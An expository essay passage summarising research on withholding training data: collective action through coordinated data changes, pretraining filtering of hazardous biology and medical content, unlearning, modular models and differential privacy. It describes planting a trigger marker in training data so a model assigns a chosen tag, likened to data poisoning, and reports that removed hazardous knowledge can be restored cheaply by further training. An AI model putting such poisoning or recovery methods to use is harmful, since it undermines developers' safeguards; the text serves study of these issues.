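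A group that keeps contributing data can sometimes achieve more than one that withdraws it, provided its members change their data in the same way. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large such a group has to be. In their main example, a platform uses a model to tag freelancers' CVs with skills. Some freelancers agree to put the same unusual but harmless marker in their CVs to get the model to give a particular tag to any CV that contains it.

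Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of people in the group. If $P_0$ is the ordinary data and $P^*$ the data as the group changes it, the company trains on

$$P = \alpha P^* + (1-\alpha)P_0$$

The group's success $S(\alpha)$ is the probability that the model gives the desired tag to a randomly chosen CV once somebody adds the marker. When members can change both the CV and the tag in the training data, the guarantee is

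$$S(\alpha) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The three other variables describe what the group is up against:

- $\xi$ is an upper limit on how often CVs with the marker occur in the ordinary data.
- $\Delta$ is the largest lead that any other tag has over the desired one among such CVs.
- $\varepsilon$ measures how far the company's model is from the best possible one. (Precisely, the model is the best one for some data distribution within a total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$.)

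The formula comes from a kind of vote. For any marked CV $x$, the best classifier chooses the tag that most often goes with it in the training data. The group supplies $\alpha P^*(x)$ examples, all with the desired tag. Everyone else supplies $(1-\alpha)P_0(x)$, among which a rival tag leads by at most $\Delta$. The group therefore wins whenever

$$\alpha P^*(x) > (1-\alpha)\,\Delta\,P_0(x)$$

Adding up the cases where this fails gives the middle term of the guarantee, and the last term allows for an imperfect model.

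Suppose the marker occurs in 0.1% of ordinary CVs, another tag always goes with it ($\Delta = 1$), and the model is the best possible. About 1% of the freelancers can then guarantee 90% success. If the marker is ten times rarer, 0.1% of them is enough. With the original marker but an imperfect model ($\varepsilon = 0.05$), the group needs about 2%. Hardt and colleagues call the smallest group that can reach a given level of success the critical mass for that level.

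They tested the theory on almost 30,000 CVs from a real freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times. When the group could change both CVs and tags, changing fewer than a hundred CVs, a fraction of 1%, gave almost perfect success. Because members can't always change the tags, another version added the marker only to CVs that already had the desired tag, which took a few hundred CVs. Better-trained models were easier to influence, as the $\varepsilon$ term suggests.

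By contrast, a data strike by 30% of users reduced the other users' benefit by only 4.2% in the larger film dataset. Strikers have less effect because they are trying to remove patterns that many other people's data also contains, while the freelancers add a pattern that hardly anyone else's data contradicts.

This also limits what the freelancers can achieve. They teach the model to respond to a marker, but it can still tag everyone else's CVs. Hardt and colleagues also analyse groups that want a model to ignore certain information, such as a sensitive personal detail. This goal is closer to a refusal, but achieving it changes how a classifier treats people and does not stop a general model from acquiring an ability. If A and B object to models that repair boilers, adding a marker to their manuals won't stop a model from learning to do so.

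Coordinated changes can be easy to make. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies music fans who promote songs by reordering their playlists. The changes leave the playlists enjoyable and require little knowledge of the model. But people have to make the same change. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that badly coordinated changes can weaken a group, so organisers may do better with a small group that follows instructions than with a larger one that doesn't.

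Several groups may want different things from the same model. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) shows that their success then depends on their sizes, whether their markers overlap, and whether they want the same result. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), one group's guaranteed success can rise while another's falls.

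The same methods can do harm. Security researchers use the term data poisoning for changes to training data that make a model less accurate or cause it to misbehave in particular circumstances. Hardt and colleagues distinguish their freelancers from attackers because the freelancers pursue legitimate interests through data about themselves. But the mathematics is much the same, and a developer looking for suspicious patterns may not be able to tell the two groups apart. Its defences against attackers could also remove the freelancers' changes.

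## Whether withheld data can stop a model from gaining an ability

Someone who objects to a model having an ability wants the model to lack it, not just to score slightly lower on a test. The number of people who would have to withhold their data along with her depends on the ability. A model can recite an obscure poem only if the poem was in its training data, but it can learn addition from almost anyone's arithmetic. Imitating a particular person and knowing a narrow field fall somewhere in between.

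### Reciting a text or a fact

An author can prevent a model from reciting her text if she controls every copy. The *New York Times* did not control every copy of its articles, so those on other sites remained after it opted out.

Facts are harder to withhold, because anyone can restate them. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to rank five million pretraining documents by their effect on each answer from two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model, at least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer. For the larger model, which was asked more obscure questions, the figure was 30%.

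For the smaller model, 22 questions had at least one match, with 30 matches in total, and the answers were often in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese. To keep a fact out of a model, a refusal would therefore have to cover every language in which the developer collects data.

### Imitating one person

A face or a painting style is different, because a model needs a fair number of examples before it can reproduce one. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, tried to find that number for early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of models that generate pictures from text. They define the imitation threshold for a person or style $j$ as

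$$\min\{k : \text{a model trained on } k \text{ images of } j \text{ produces recognisable images of } j\}$$

Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model with different numbers of images, which they estimate would cost $10 million for one subject with 100,000 images. They instead compared many people within models that already existed:

1. They collected four sets of 400 names: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists.
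2. They estimated how many training images showed each person or style, by searching the captions for the name and checking the pictures with a recognition model. (Only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a subject actually showed it.)
3. They had each model generate 1,000 images per name and scored how closely these resembled the training images.
4. They sorted the names by number of training images and used a statistical test to find the point where the scores first jumped.

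| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarise these thresholds as 200 to 600 images and conclude that the models cannot imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times. But three of the eight figures in the table are below 200, so a model might still be able to imitate an artist with 150 pictures online. The method agrees fairly well with human judgement. When 15 people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, their verdicts matched the threshold 82.5% of the time, and an art expert's verdicts on 20 styles matched it 95% of the time.

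The method assumes that every image of a person contributes equally to the model's ability to imitate them, which Verma and colleagues acknowledge is not true. The model imitated Cacee Cobb poorly even though the training data had 706 images of her, well above the celebrity threshold. She was alone in only six of those images. Politicians with few images appeared alone about twice as often as comparable celebrities, which may be why the threshold for politicians is lower. Someone who wants to avoid imitation would therefore probably gain more by withholding a few clear portraits than many group photographs.

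Counting images by name can also mislead. Only 172 images were captioned "Thandiwe Newton", but the model imitated the actor well because 12,177 more were captioned "Thandie Newton".

Other people supply many of the images of an artist's work. Suppose a modern painter has 300 pictures in the training set, 80 from her own website and 220 posted by galleries, buyers and fans. If the threshold for imitation is 198 pictures, her refusal leaves 220 and the model can still imitate her. At least 23 of the other pictures would also have to be removed. A painter with 250 pictures, 80 of them her own, could get below the threshold by herself. Van Gogh has about 213,000, so no single museum's refusal would bring him below it.

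Even if withholding data keeps a model from learning an ability during its original training, someone could add that ability later. Verma and colleagues point out that methods such as DreamBooth can teach a finished model to imitate a subject from very few images. A fan with a handful of the painter's pictures could therefore give the model the ability she had tried to prevent by withholding her work.

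### Removing a whole subject

Developers can remove far more training data than any one contributor can withhold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing data can keep a language model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They measured that knowledge with public questions designed as a fairly harmless substitute for the dangerous material.

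The team used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 relevant documents. Their strong filter deleted every document containing two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents for a later training stage. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, on the same number of tokens.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test in which the model rates each possible answer separately. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on questions about other subjects, common sense, and reading comprehension.

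Which data a group withholds can matter much more than how much it withholds. Fan and colleagues applied websites' opt-outs, which removed a share of the data similar to what O'Brien and colleagues removed, with almost no loss of general knowledge. The opt-outs left other pages on each subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on one subject.

In medicine, leaving out the sites that block crawlers had only a modest effect on a model's knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed medical content wherever a classifier found it. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects did not noticeably change.

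Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering. One dropped whole documents that the classifier judged to be medical. The other dropped individual medical tokens, so it could remove a sentence about salmonella from an article on growing vegetables. For each method, they worked out how much computation a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text equally well. With document filtering, the largest model matched an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. With token filtering, the fraction was less than one in 7,000.

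A model evidently learns a good deal from stray passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. An opt-out is more like filtering out whole documents than individual passages, because it covers a site or a page. If every medical site opted out, a model could still learn some medicine from novels, news stories and gardening advice.

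A few mistakes can also make filtering much less effective. The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors, even a small increase greatly weakened the filter, while further errors did less additional harm. Similarly, if nearly everyone refuses to let their data be used, the first few people who allow it may do the most to restore the ability.

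So far, filtering has become more effective as models have grown. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because models that are capable enough might learn from the few samples the filter misses.

### Data held by a small group

A small group has the best chance of limiting a model's ability if it holds almost all the data on a subject that the model can't learn from other data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. The team trained models with up to three billion parameters, leaving out different sets of virus proteins.

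As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they became better at predicting the effects of mutations. Those trained without virus proteins improved 99% as much as normal on other proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. In models with 650 million parameters, leaving out only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries) raised the prediction error on viral proteins almost two thirds as much as leaving out all virus proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

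Performance fell mostly on the virus families that the team had removed from the training data. Laboratories that held all the data on one family could therefore keep a model from performing well on that family, whatever others contributed. But most of the relevant sequences are already public, so the laboratories would have had to decide to withhold them before publication.

### How the knowledge comes back

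Withheld information can still reach a model after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A model that can search the web could find such a passage, so keeping a boiler manual out of training won't stop a chatbot from reading it online when a customer asks.

Anyone who has a copy of the model can also train it further. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected after pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that a run that size costs about $50 in computing, and they restored their own models' knowledge of virus proteins for less than $80.

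*DETER* (2026) reports much faster recovery in a model with about a billion parameters. After developers had filtered out medical text, 100,000 tokens of it, or about 200 boiler guides of 500 tokens each, were enough to return the model's predictions of such text to the unfiltered level. The test measured only predictions of medical text, which may recover sooner than the ability to answer hard questions.

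Computing is cheap here, but suitable data may not be. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 to make the biology dataset and the related datasets and tests published with it. A group that controls the only copies of some data therefore has more power than a group whose data anyone can download.

Data that nobody withheld can also help a model recover an ability. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The unfiltered model still did better when it got the same extra training.

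O'Brien and colleagues also had another model rewrite the biology papers to include errors, then added the results to the training data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often increased the model's score. The team suspects that even wrong papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well. A campaign to spoil data could backfire in the same way.

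### Who chose the subject

In all of these filtering experiments, researchers chose which subject to filter out, and the people who wrote the documents had no say in whether their work was kept or removed. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much, so they also removed some harmless biology.

Developers could use the same power to keep a model from learning things that contributors want it to know. *Position* (2026), a critique of alignment methods as tools for censorship, points out that simple filters can remove particular facts or historical events, and classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. Someone who filters a public dataset can also change other developers' models without those developers knowing. Opting out doesn't protect a contributor from such filtering, although her opt-out alone can't have the same effect.

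Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Withholding angry posts might therefore do little to limit how rude a model can be.

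### Reasoning and other general skills

For reasoning, even identifying whose data a model depends on is hard. Ruis and colleagues tested their models on simple mathematics as well as factual questions. The mathematics covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for only 7.4% of the mathematics questions with the smaller model, and for none with the larger one. Some of the answers were elsewhere in the five million documents, but the models did not seem to rely on them.

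The influential documents tended to show a method. For questions about slopes, they included code and textbook formulas that worked for any two points. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to others in a similar way, which was not true of factual questions. The models also generally relied less on each document when reasoning than when recalling facts.

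The team searched a sample of 2.5 billion tokens by hand and found 20 different documents that showed how to calculate a slope. At that rate, a training set as large as Olmo 3's, with 5.93 trillion tokens, would contain about 47,000. To keep the model from learning the method, the people who wrote nearly all of these documents would have to refuse to let their writing be used, as would anyone else whose writing allowed the model to work it out. This estimate is very rough because the two datasets differ and the search by hand probably missed some documents.

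Ruis and colleagues could examine only part of the pretraining data, so they may have missed a few rare but important documents. They think this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so clearly relevant. They did not repeat the pretraining without those documents, but they did test their method on a smaller scale. Removing influential examples from fine-tuning data lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The study covers only easy mathematics, and its results may not hold for other kinds of reasoning.

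A developer may not need people's data to teach some of these skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training models first on data generated by simple algorithms, which teaches elementary skills and improves later training on ordinary text. A model can also be given methods after training, just as it can be given facts. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), models did better in mathematics, science and coding when they looked up procedures from earlier solutions while working on a problem.

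### Working out what nobody supplied

A model may also infer a fact that every contributor has withheld. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by giving five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the distances and directions between these cities and others at least 2,000 kilometres away. None of the training examples included the real name behind the code name.

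The models gave the right name 56% of the time on average when asked afterwards what City 50337 was. They could also answer questions about the country and its food. The prompt contained none of the distances, so the models must have combined them during training.

In another task, the researchers trained models on the results of single flips of biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. If 1,000 people each had one flip to contribute, 879 would have to withhold theirs to bring the total below 122. The models often estimated the bias poorly, but in 30 of 32 cases the researchers could tell from the estimates which coin a model had been trained on.

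These tasks were easier than inferring a dangerous or private fact from the web. The models had already learned about Paris in pretraining and only had to connect it with a code name. They were also given thousands of examples made for the purpose, yet they failed on some of the more complicated tasks. *Connecting the Dots* concludes that models of the time were unlikely to manage anything complex enough to matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given, and both models are now very old.

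The researchers repeated one task with Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and got similar results. Later work has found related kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose risky options and could then report that they were risk-takers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain patterns in later data. These results make it less safe to assume that a model lacks a fact just because nobody supplied it.

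### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If a model needs a critical amount of data to gain an ability, a large enough group could prevent that by withholding their data. If the ability instead improves steadily with more data, each refusal only makes the model slightly worse. Researchers disagree about which case is more common.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some researchers use the word more loosely, for anything a model can do without being explicitly trained to do it. In the boiler example, some questions need both a manual and a glossary. A capability that is emergent in that sense could appear suddenly or gradually.

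The main objection to sudden emergence is that it may come from how researchers score the tests. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it. If a task has ten steps, and the model has the same independent chance $p$ of getting each one right, its chance of a completely correct answer is $p^{10}$.

| Each step right | All ten steps right |
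|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 70% | 3% |

If refusals gradually lowered a model's chance of getting each step right from 95% to 80%, a test that gave credit for each step would show a modest decline, while one that gave credit only for complete answers would show the ability almost disappearing. Which test matters depends on the contributor's objection. Someone who doesn't want models to repair boilers has achieved a lot if nine out of ten repairs fail, even if the model still knows most of the steps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes a similar middle position, that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on what counts as mastering it.

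Another proposal defines emergence by a model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text, instead of its size. An ability is emergent if it appears only in models with a low enough loss. Campaigners could in principle estimate how many refusals would push the loss above that level. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites two models that predicted text equally well and still differed greatly in what they could do. The filtering experiments also suggest that overall loss is a poor guide to specific abilities, since removing medical text hardly affected a model's performance on other subjects.

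Random variation between training runs makes a threshold harder to find. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows that an ability can appear abruptly in one series of models even though the probability that a training run will produce it changes gradually. Refusals might therefore make an ability less likely without ruling it out, and a developer that could afford to train the model again could still get the ability.

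Most of this debate is about what happens as models grow with more data and computation, not what happens when particular people withhold their data. We therefore can't use these results to work out how many people would have to refuse to stop a model from gaining an ability. A developer could also respond to missing data by training a larger model or buying substitute data.

### Whose decision can limit an ability

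A novelist who objects to AI-written fiction can keep a model from reciting her unpublished manuscript by withholding it from training. She may also keep the model from imitating her style, if she controls most of what has been published under her name and nobody later gives the model samples. The number of examples a model needs to imitate a style may be quite different for text than for pictures.

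If all living novelists refused to let their work be used for training, they could probably keep a model from learning about much recent fiction, unless reviews, summaries and fan sites supplied the same information. They could not withhold novels that are out of copyright, or the many other texts from which a model can learn to tell a story. They would therefore need the developer's cooperation to keep a model from writing novels at all.

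The developer could leave out all fiction, including work by authors who want it in the training set. Even this might only keep the model from writing good novels until someone gave it some to learn from. To prevent a skill as general as reasoning, a developer would have to remove so much data that the model would be of little use for anything else. The developer's more practical choices are whether to train a model that capable, whether to release it, and what to let people use it for.

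## Systems built so that data can be withdrawn

A developer that expects some contributors to withdraw their data can plan for this before training. It can give each data owner a separate part of the model and remove that part if the owner leaves. It can organise training so that only a small part has to be repeated after a withdrawal. Or it can limit how much any one person's data affects the model. All of these make contributions easier to separate, but they require somewhat more computation or reduce the model's performance somewhat.

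### A module for each data owner

The Allen Institute for AI and several universities released a language model called FlexOlmo in July 2025. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe it as a mixture of experts. At each layer, such a model has several alternative networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. FlexOlmo lets the owners train them separately:

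1. The developer trains a public model with seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text, then freezes it so that its parameters no longer change.
2. Each owner copies the public model's feedforward networks, which hold most of its parameters, and trains the copy on its own data for 50 billion tokens. The frozen originals run alongside, so the copy learns to work with them. This copy is the owner's module, and the data never leaves the owner's computers.
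3. The owner turns a sample of 1,000 documents into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about) and averages them. Training then adjusts this average along with the module.
4. The developer puts the modules side by side and stacks the owners' embeddings to form the router. For a token represented by $x$, module $i$ scores $r_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $r_i$ is its owner's embedding and $b_i$ is a handicap that makes up for the modules never having trained together. The four experts with the highest scores process the token.
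5. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes its module and embedding, without retraining anything.

In a version with four datasets, training the modules without the frozen originals lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

For the full experiment, Shi and colleagues used seven datasets to stand in for closed collections of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The datasets ranged from 9.9 to 201.9 billion tokens. The researchers report that the combined model had an average relative gain of 41% over the public model on 31 tasks, although their printed average scores, 42.4 for the public model and 52.4 for the combined one, imply a gain of about 24%. The combined model also scored 10.1% higher than the best earlier method of merging separately trained models.

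| Test | Public model | Best model trained on one closed dataset | FlexOlmo, all modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 68.7 | 64.7 | 70.8 |
| Five tests with written answers | 58.8 | 52.1 | 59.8 |
| MMLU | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |

In the first two rows, no closed dataset improved on the public model by itself, but the combination did. The developer can remove any module cleanly, but the benefits are still non-separable because what the model loses depends on which other modules remain.

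The evidence for this is modest. The single-dataset models make a weak comparison because further training on narrow material had reduced their general ability. The gain on written answers also appeared only after an optional step, in which the developer trains the router a little more on public data. Without that step, the combination scored 53.2, below the public model. Adding one module at a time to the public model would be a better test.

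To test an opt-out, the team removed the news module. The model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. However, the public model scored 76.0 at writing news even though the team had filtered news articles out of its training data, so if every owner withdrew, the model would still write news almost as well as before.

Removal can also be incomplete. The optional router training adjusts all the owners' embeddings together, so the remaining owners' embeddings could keep a slight trace of a removed module unless the developer repeats this step. Anyone who has already downloaded the full model also still has the module.

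Someone might also extract an owner's documents from its module. To measure this risk, Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, which had never trained on the documents, 1.6% for a model trained only on the mathematics data, and 0.7% for FlexOlmo. They consider this acceptable for many owners but recommend differential privacy for sensitive data.

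The router also reveals some information about the private data. *MetaMoE* (2026), which proposes a successor to FlexOlmo, points out that an owner's embedding starts as the plain average of its private data. If the average covers $N$ documents, changing one of them can shift it by up to $2B/N$, where $B$ is the greatest length an embedding can have. This shift is negligible for a million documents but can reach a fifth of $B$ for ten. MetaMoE mixes similar public documents into the average, which hides the private part from anyone who doesn't know how many documents the owner has.

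A more basic obstacle is that small contributors have too little data for their own module. Each module has roughly four billion parameters, and the 50 billion training tokens equal 100 million boiler guides of 500 tokens each. A large forum could have its own module, but if the woman who posted one guide there wanted to leave, the forum would have to retrain the module without her guide or withdraw everybody's posts. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies modular experts to post-training, which uses much smaller datasets, so somewhat smaller owners might be able to take part.

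### Retraining on divided data

Unlearning is an attempt to remove data from a model that has already been trained on it along with everyone else's. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard for this. Training is partly random, so the standard applies to the probability distribution of the models a method could produce. After a withdrawal, that distribution must be exactly the same as for models trained without the data.

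Retraining a model from scratch without the withdrawn data removes that data's influence but takes a lot of computation. "Machine Unlearning" proposes a method called SISA that achieves the same result with less. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. When someone withdraws their data, the developer returns to the copy saved before the slice containing it and retrains only that model from there, without the withdrawn data.

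| Task | Withdrawals | Speed compared with full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet, a harder image task | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

These results are for data split into 20 shards of 50 slices each. The loss in ImageNet accuracy fell to about two points when training started from a model already trained on other data, but people whose data went into that earlier model could not withdraw in the same way.

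Accuracy falls because no single model is trained on all the data. If A's boiler manual and C's glossary are in different shards, the system will miss the three questions that need both documents, however well it combines the two models' answers. SISA makes the contributions more separable partly by preventing the model from learning things that require combining them.

Sharding also works badly when there are many withdrawals. Bourtoule and colleagues find that its gain disappears once there are three times as many withdrawals as shards. With 20 shards, 60 random withdrawals would on average affect 19 of them, so the developer would have to retrain almost everything. A large owner such as a newspaper is easier to accommodate, because the developer can put its data in a separate shard and drop that shard's model when the newspaper leaves.

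The guarantee assumes that people's decisions to withdraw do not depend on the model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that the guarantee can fail if they do, for example when someone withdraws because of what a chatbot said about her. Drawing each shard independently, so that one record may be in several shards, makes it possible to restore the guarantee.

None of this helps with a model trained in the ordinary way. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 405B. Its developers did not divide its training so that data could be withdrawn, and nobody can add the division afterwards.

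### Changing a finished model

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) explains that approximate methods dominate because exact ones do not scale to training large language models. Approximate methods adjust a finished model until its outputs no longer seem to reflect the unwanted material. Gradient ascent, for instance, runs training in reverse to make the model worse at predicting certain texts. Other methods scramble the model's internal representation of a subject. Researchers usually judge the result by asking the model questions.

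Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 such methods on four models. In one test, they tried to make Llama-3.1-8B forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They checked whether it still knew virology, college biology and computer security, as it was supposed to, and then trained it further to see whether the forgotten knowledge came back. The table shows four of the methods.

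| Method | Share of accuracy lost on hazardous questions | Share lost on neighbouring subjects | Points regained after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.1% | 1.6% | Under 1 |
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | 27 |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | 30 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | About 1 at most |

Three of the 12 methods, including ATU, changed almost nothing. Four, including gradient ascent, lowered the model's score on the hazardous questions to chance but also badly damaged its general abilities, so there was little left for further training to restore. RMU was the most selective. The results for the methods that ended at chance imply that the original model scored about 56%, so RMU lowered the score by about 27 points. Further training restored nearly all of them.

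This tested forgetting a subject, which is harder than forgetting a single document. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses made-up biographies, which are closer to one person's data, and also finds that models quickly recover the content after several common unlearning methods. Its own method resists recovery for longer but still falls short of retraining. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which includes tests in other languages, reports that a model with good results on ordinary questions may still reveal the information to people who try to recover it.

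Other people's data can also restore a deleted fact. Suppose a model has unlearned that Anna lives in Leeds but retains the facts that she teaches at a certain school and that the school is in Leeds. Those two facts form a chain from which the model can infer that she probably lives there. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) measures whether unlearning breaks such chains. It rates a chain's strength by the model's confidence in its least certain fact, so removing any one fact is enough to break the chain. But several chains may lead to the deleted fact, and they may rely on facts that other contributors supplied and want the model to keep.

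### What removal cannot reach

Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing the model's outputs. A developer can suppress an answer while the data still shapes the parameters, or remove the data and find that the model still produces the same answer. Suppression may therefore not satisfy a law that requires deletion, and deletion may not help a person who wants a chatbot to stop producing text about her.

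Even perfect unlearning of a person's data leaves a data externality, because a model can still use other people's data to infer things about that person. In one example, a developer retrains a model from scratch without a woman's data, but the model still learns from many people like her. When a user enters the woman's address and some demographic details, the model combines these with what it has learned and correctly infers something about her health.

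The same happens with creative work. An image model called CommonCanvas was trained without any in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, but its training data included personal photographs that showed him, and the model could still respond to his name. To prevent this by filtering the training data, a developer would have to decide how much related material to remove. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman, where removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work but would remove far more than anyone intended.

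A filter on the model's output is less drastic, but it has to recognise Spiderman. Similarly, a company that wants to block a private person's details has to keep enough of those details to recognise them in the output.

### Withdrawals that expose other people

Even exact retraining can harm people who leave their data in. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) studied an attack for detecting whether a model was trained on a particular record. If the model was trained only on cancer patients, a successful attack would reveal a diagnosis. They used 50,000 small photographs and set the attack to raise only one false alarm in 10,000. It correctly identified 1.5% of the training images, mostly unusual ones.

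The team removed the 5,000 most exposed images and retrained the model. Overall exposure fell, but the attack now identified 0.6% of the remaining 45,000 images, up from 0.1% before the removal.

Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer exposes the next. An image that looked fairly ordinary beside stranger ones stands out once those are removed. For one image, removing ten carefully chosen others raised the attack's success rate from 66% to 81% (guessing would give 50%). Removing 5,000 images at random made almost no difference, so the smaller dataset did not cause the increase.

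A company could thus tell a patient that her record is safe, and that could become false because other patients withdrew. The people most at risk have the most reason to withdraw, and their withdrawal exposes those who remain. Someone who controlled enough records similar to the patient's could expose her on purpose by asking the company to delete them.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the effect in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on text that contained many email addresses, each appearing once, and gave it 25,000 prompts. When they removed every address the model had produced and retrained it, it produced addresses it hadn't produced before. New addresses stopped appearing after four rounds of removal. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, unlike in the image experiment.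 Retraining without removing anything exposed fewer new addresses, so chance alone doesn't explain the result.

More participation can be just as risky. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses in the training data, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. The original addresses also became easier to extract. A person's exposure therefore depends on whether others join or leave.

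### Limiting how much anyone's data matters

Differential privacy is a guarantee about the training method, so it does not depend on removing the right records. *Crowding Out The Noise* gives the standard definition. Let $d$ and $d'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a training method that involves some randomness. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

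$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that one record can hardly change the probability of any result. The parameter $\delta$ allows for a very small chance that this limit fails.

The usual way to achieve this is to change every update in training. The program computes a gradient for each example, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise to the sum. The limit restricts how much one example can change the model in each update, and the noise helps to hide whether the example was used.

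Differential privacy is different from forgetting. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that each record still has some influence on the model unless $\varepsilon$ is zero, and that a model could not learn at all if no record influenced it. The guarantee also does not stop a man's genome from revealing something about his sister.

The same limit applies to what a person can achieve by refusing. If $k$ people withdraw, the inequality applies $k$ times in a row, so $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$. $\delta$ also grows, but is small enough to ignore here. Suppose each person has one record, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and a model trained on everyone's data has a 90% chance of gaining some ability. After $k$ people withdraw, the chance is at least the larger of $0.9e^{-k\varepsilon}$ and $1 - 0.1e^{k\varepsilon}$.

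| People who withdraw | Lowest possible chance that the model gains the ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 89.9% |
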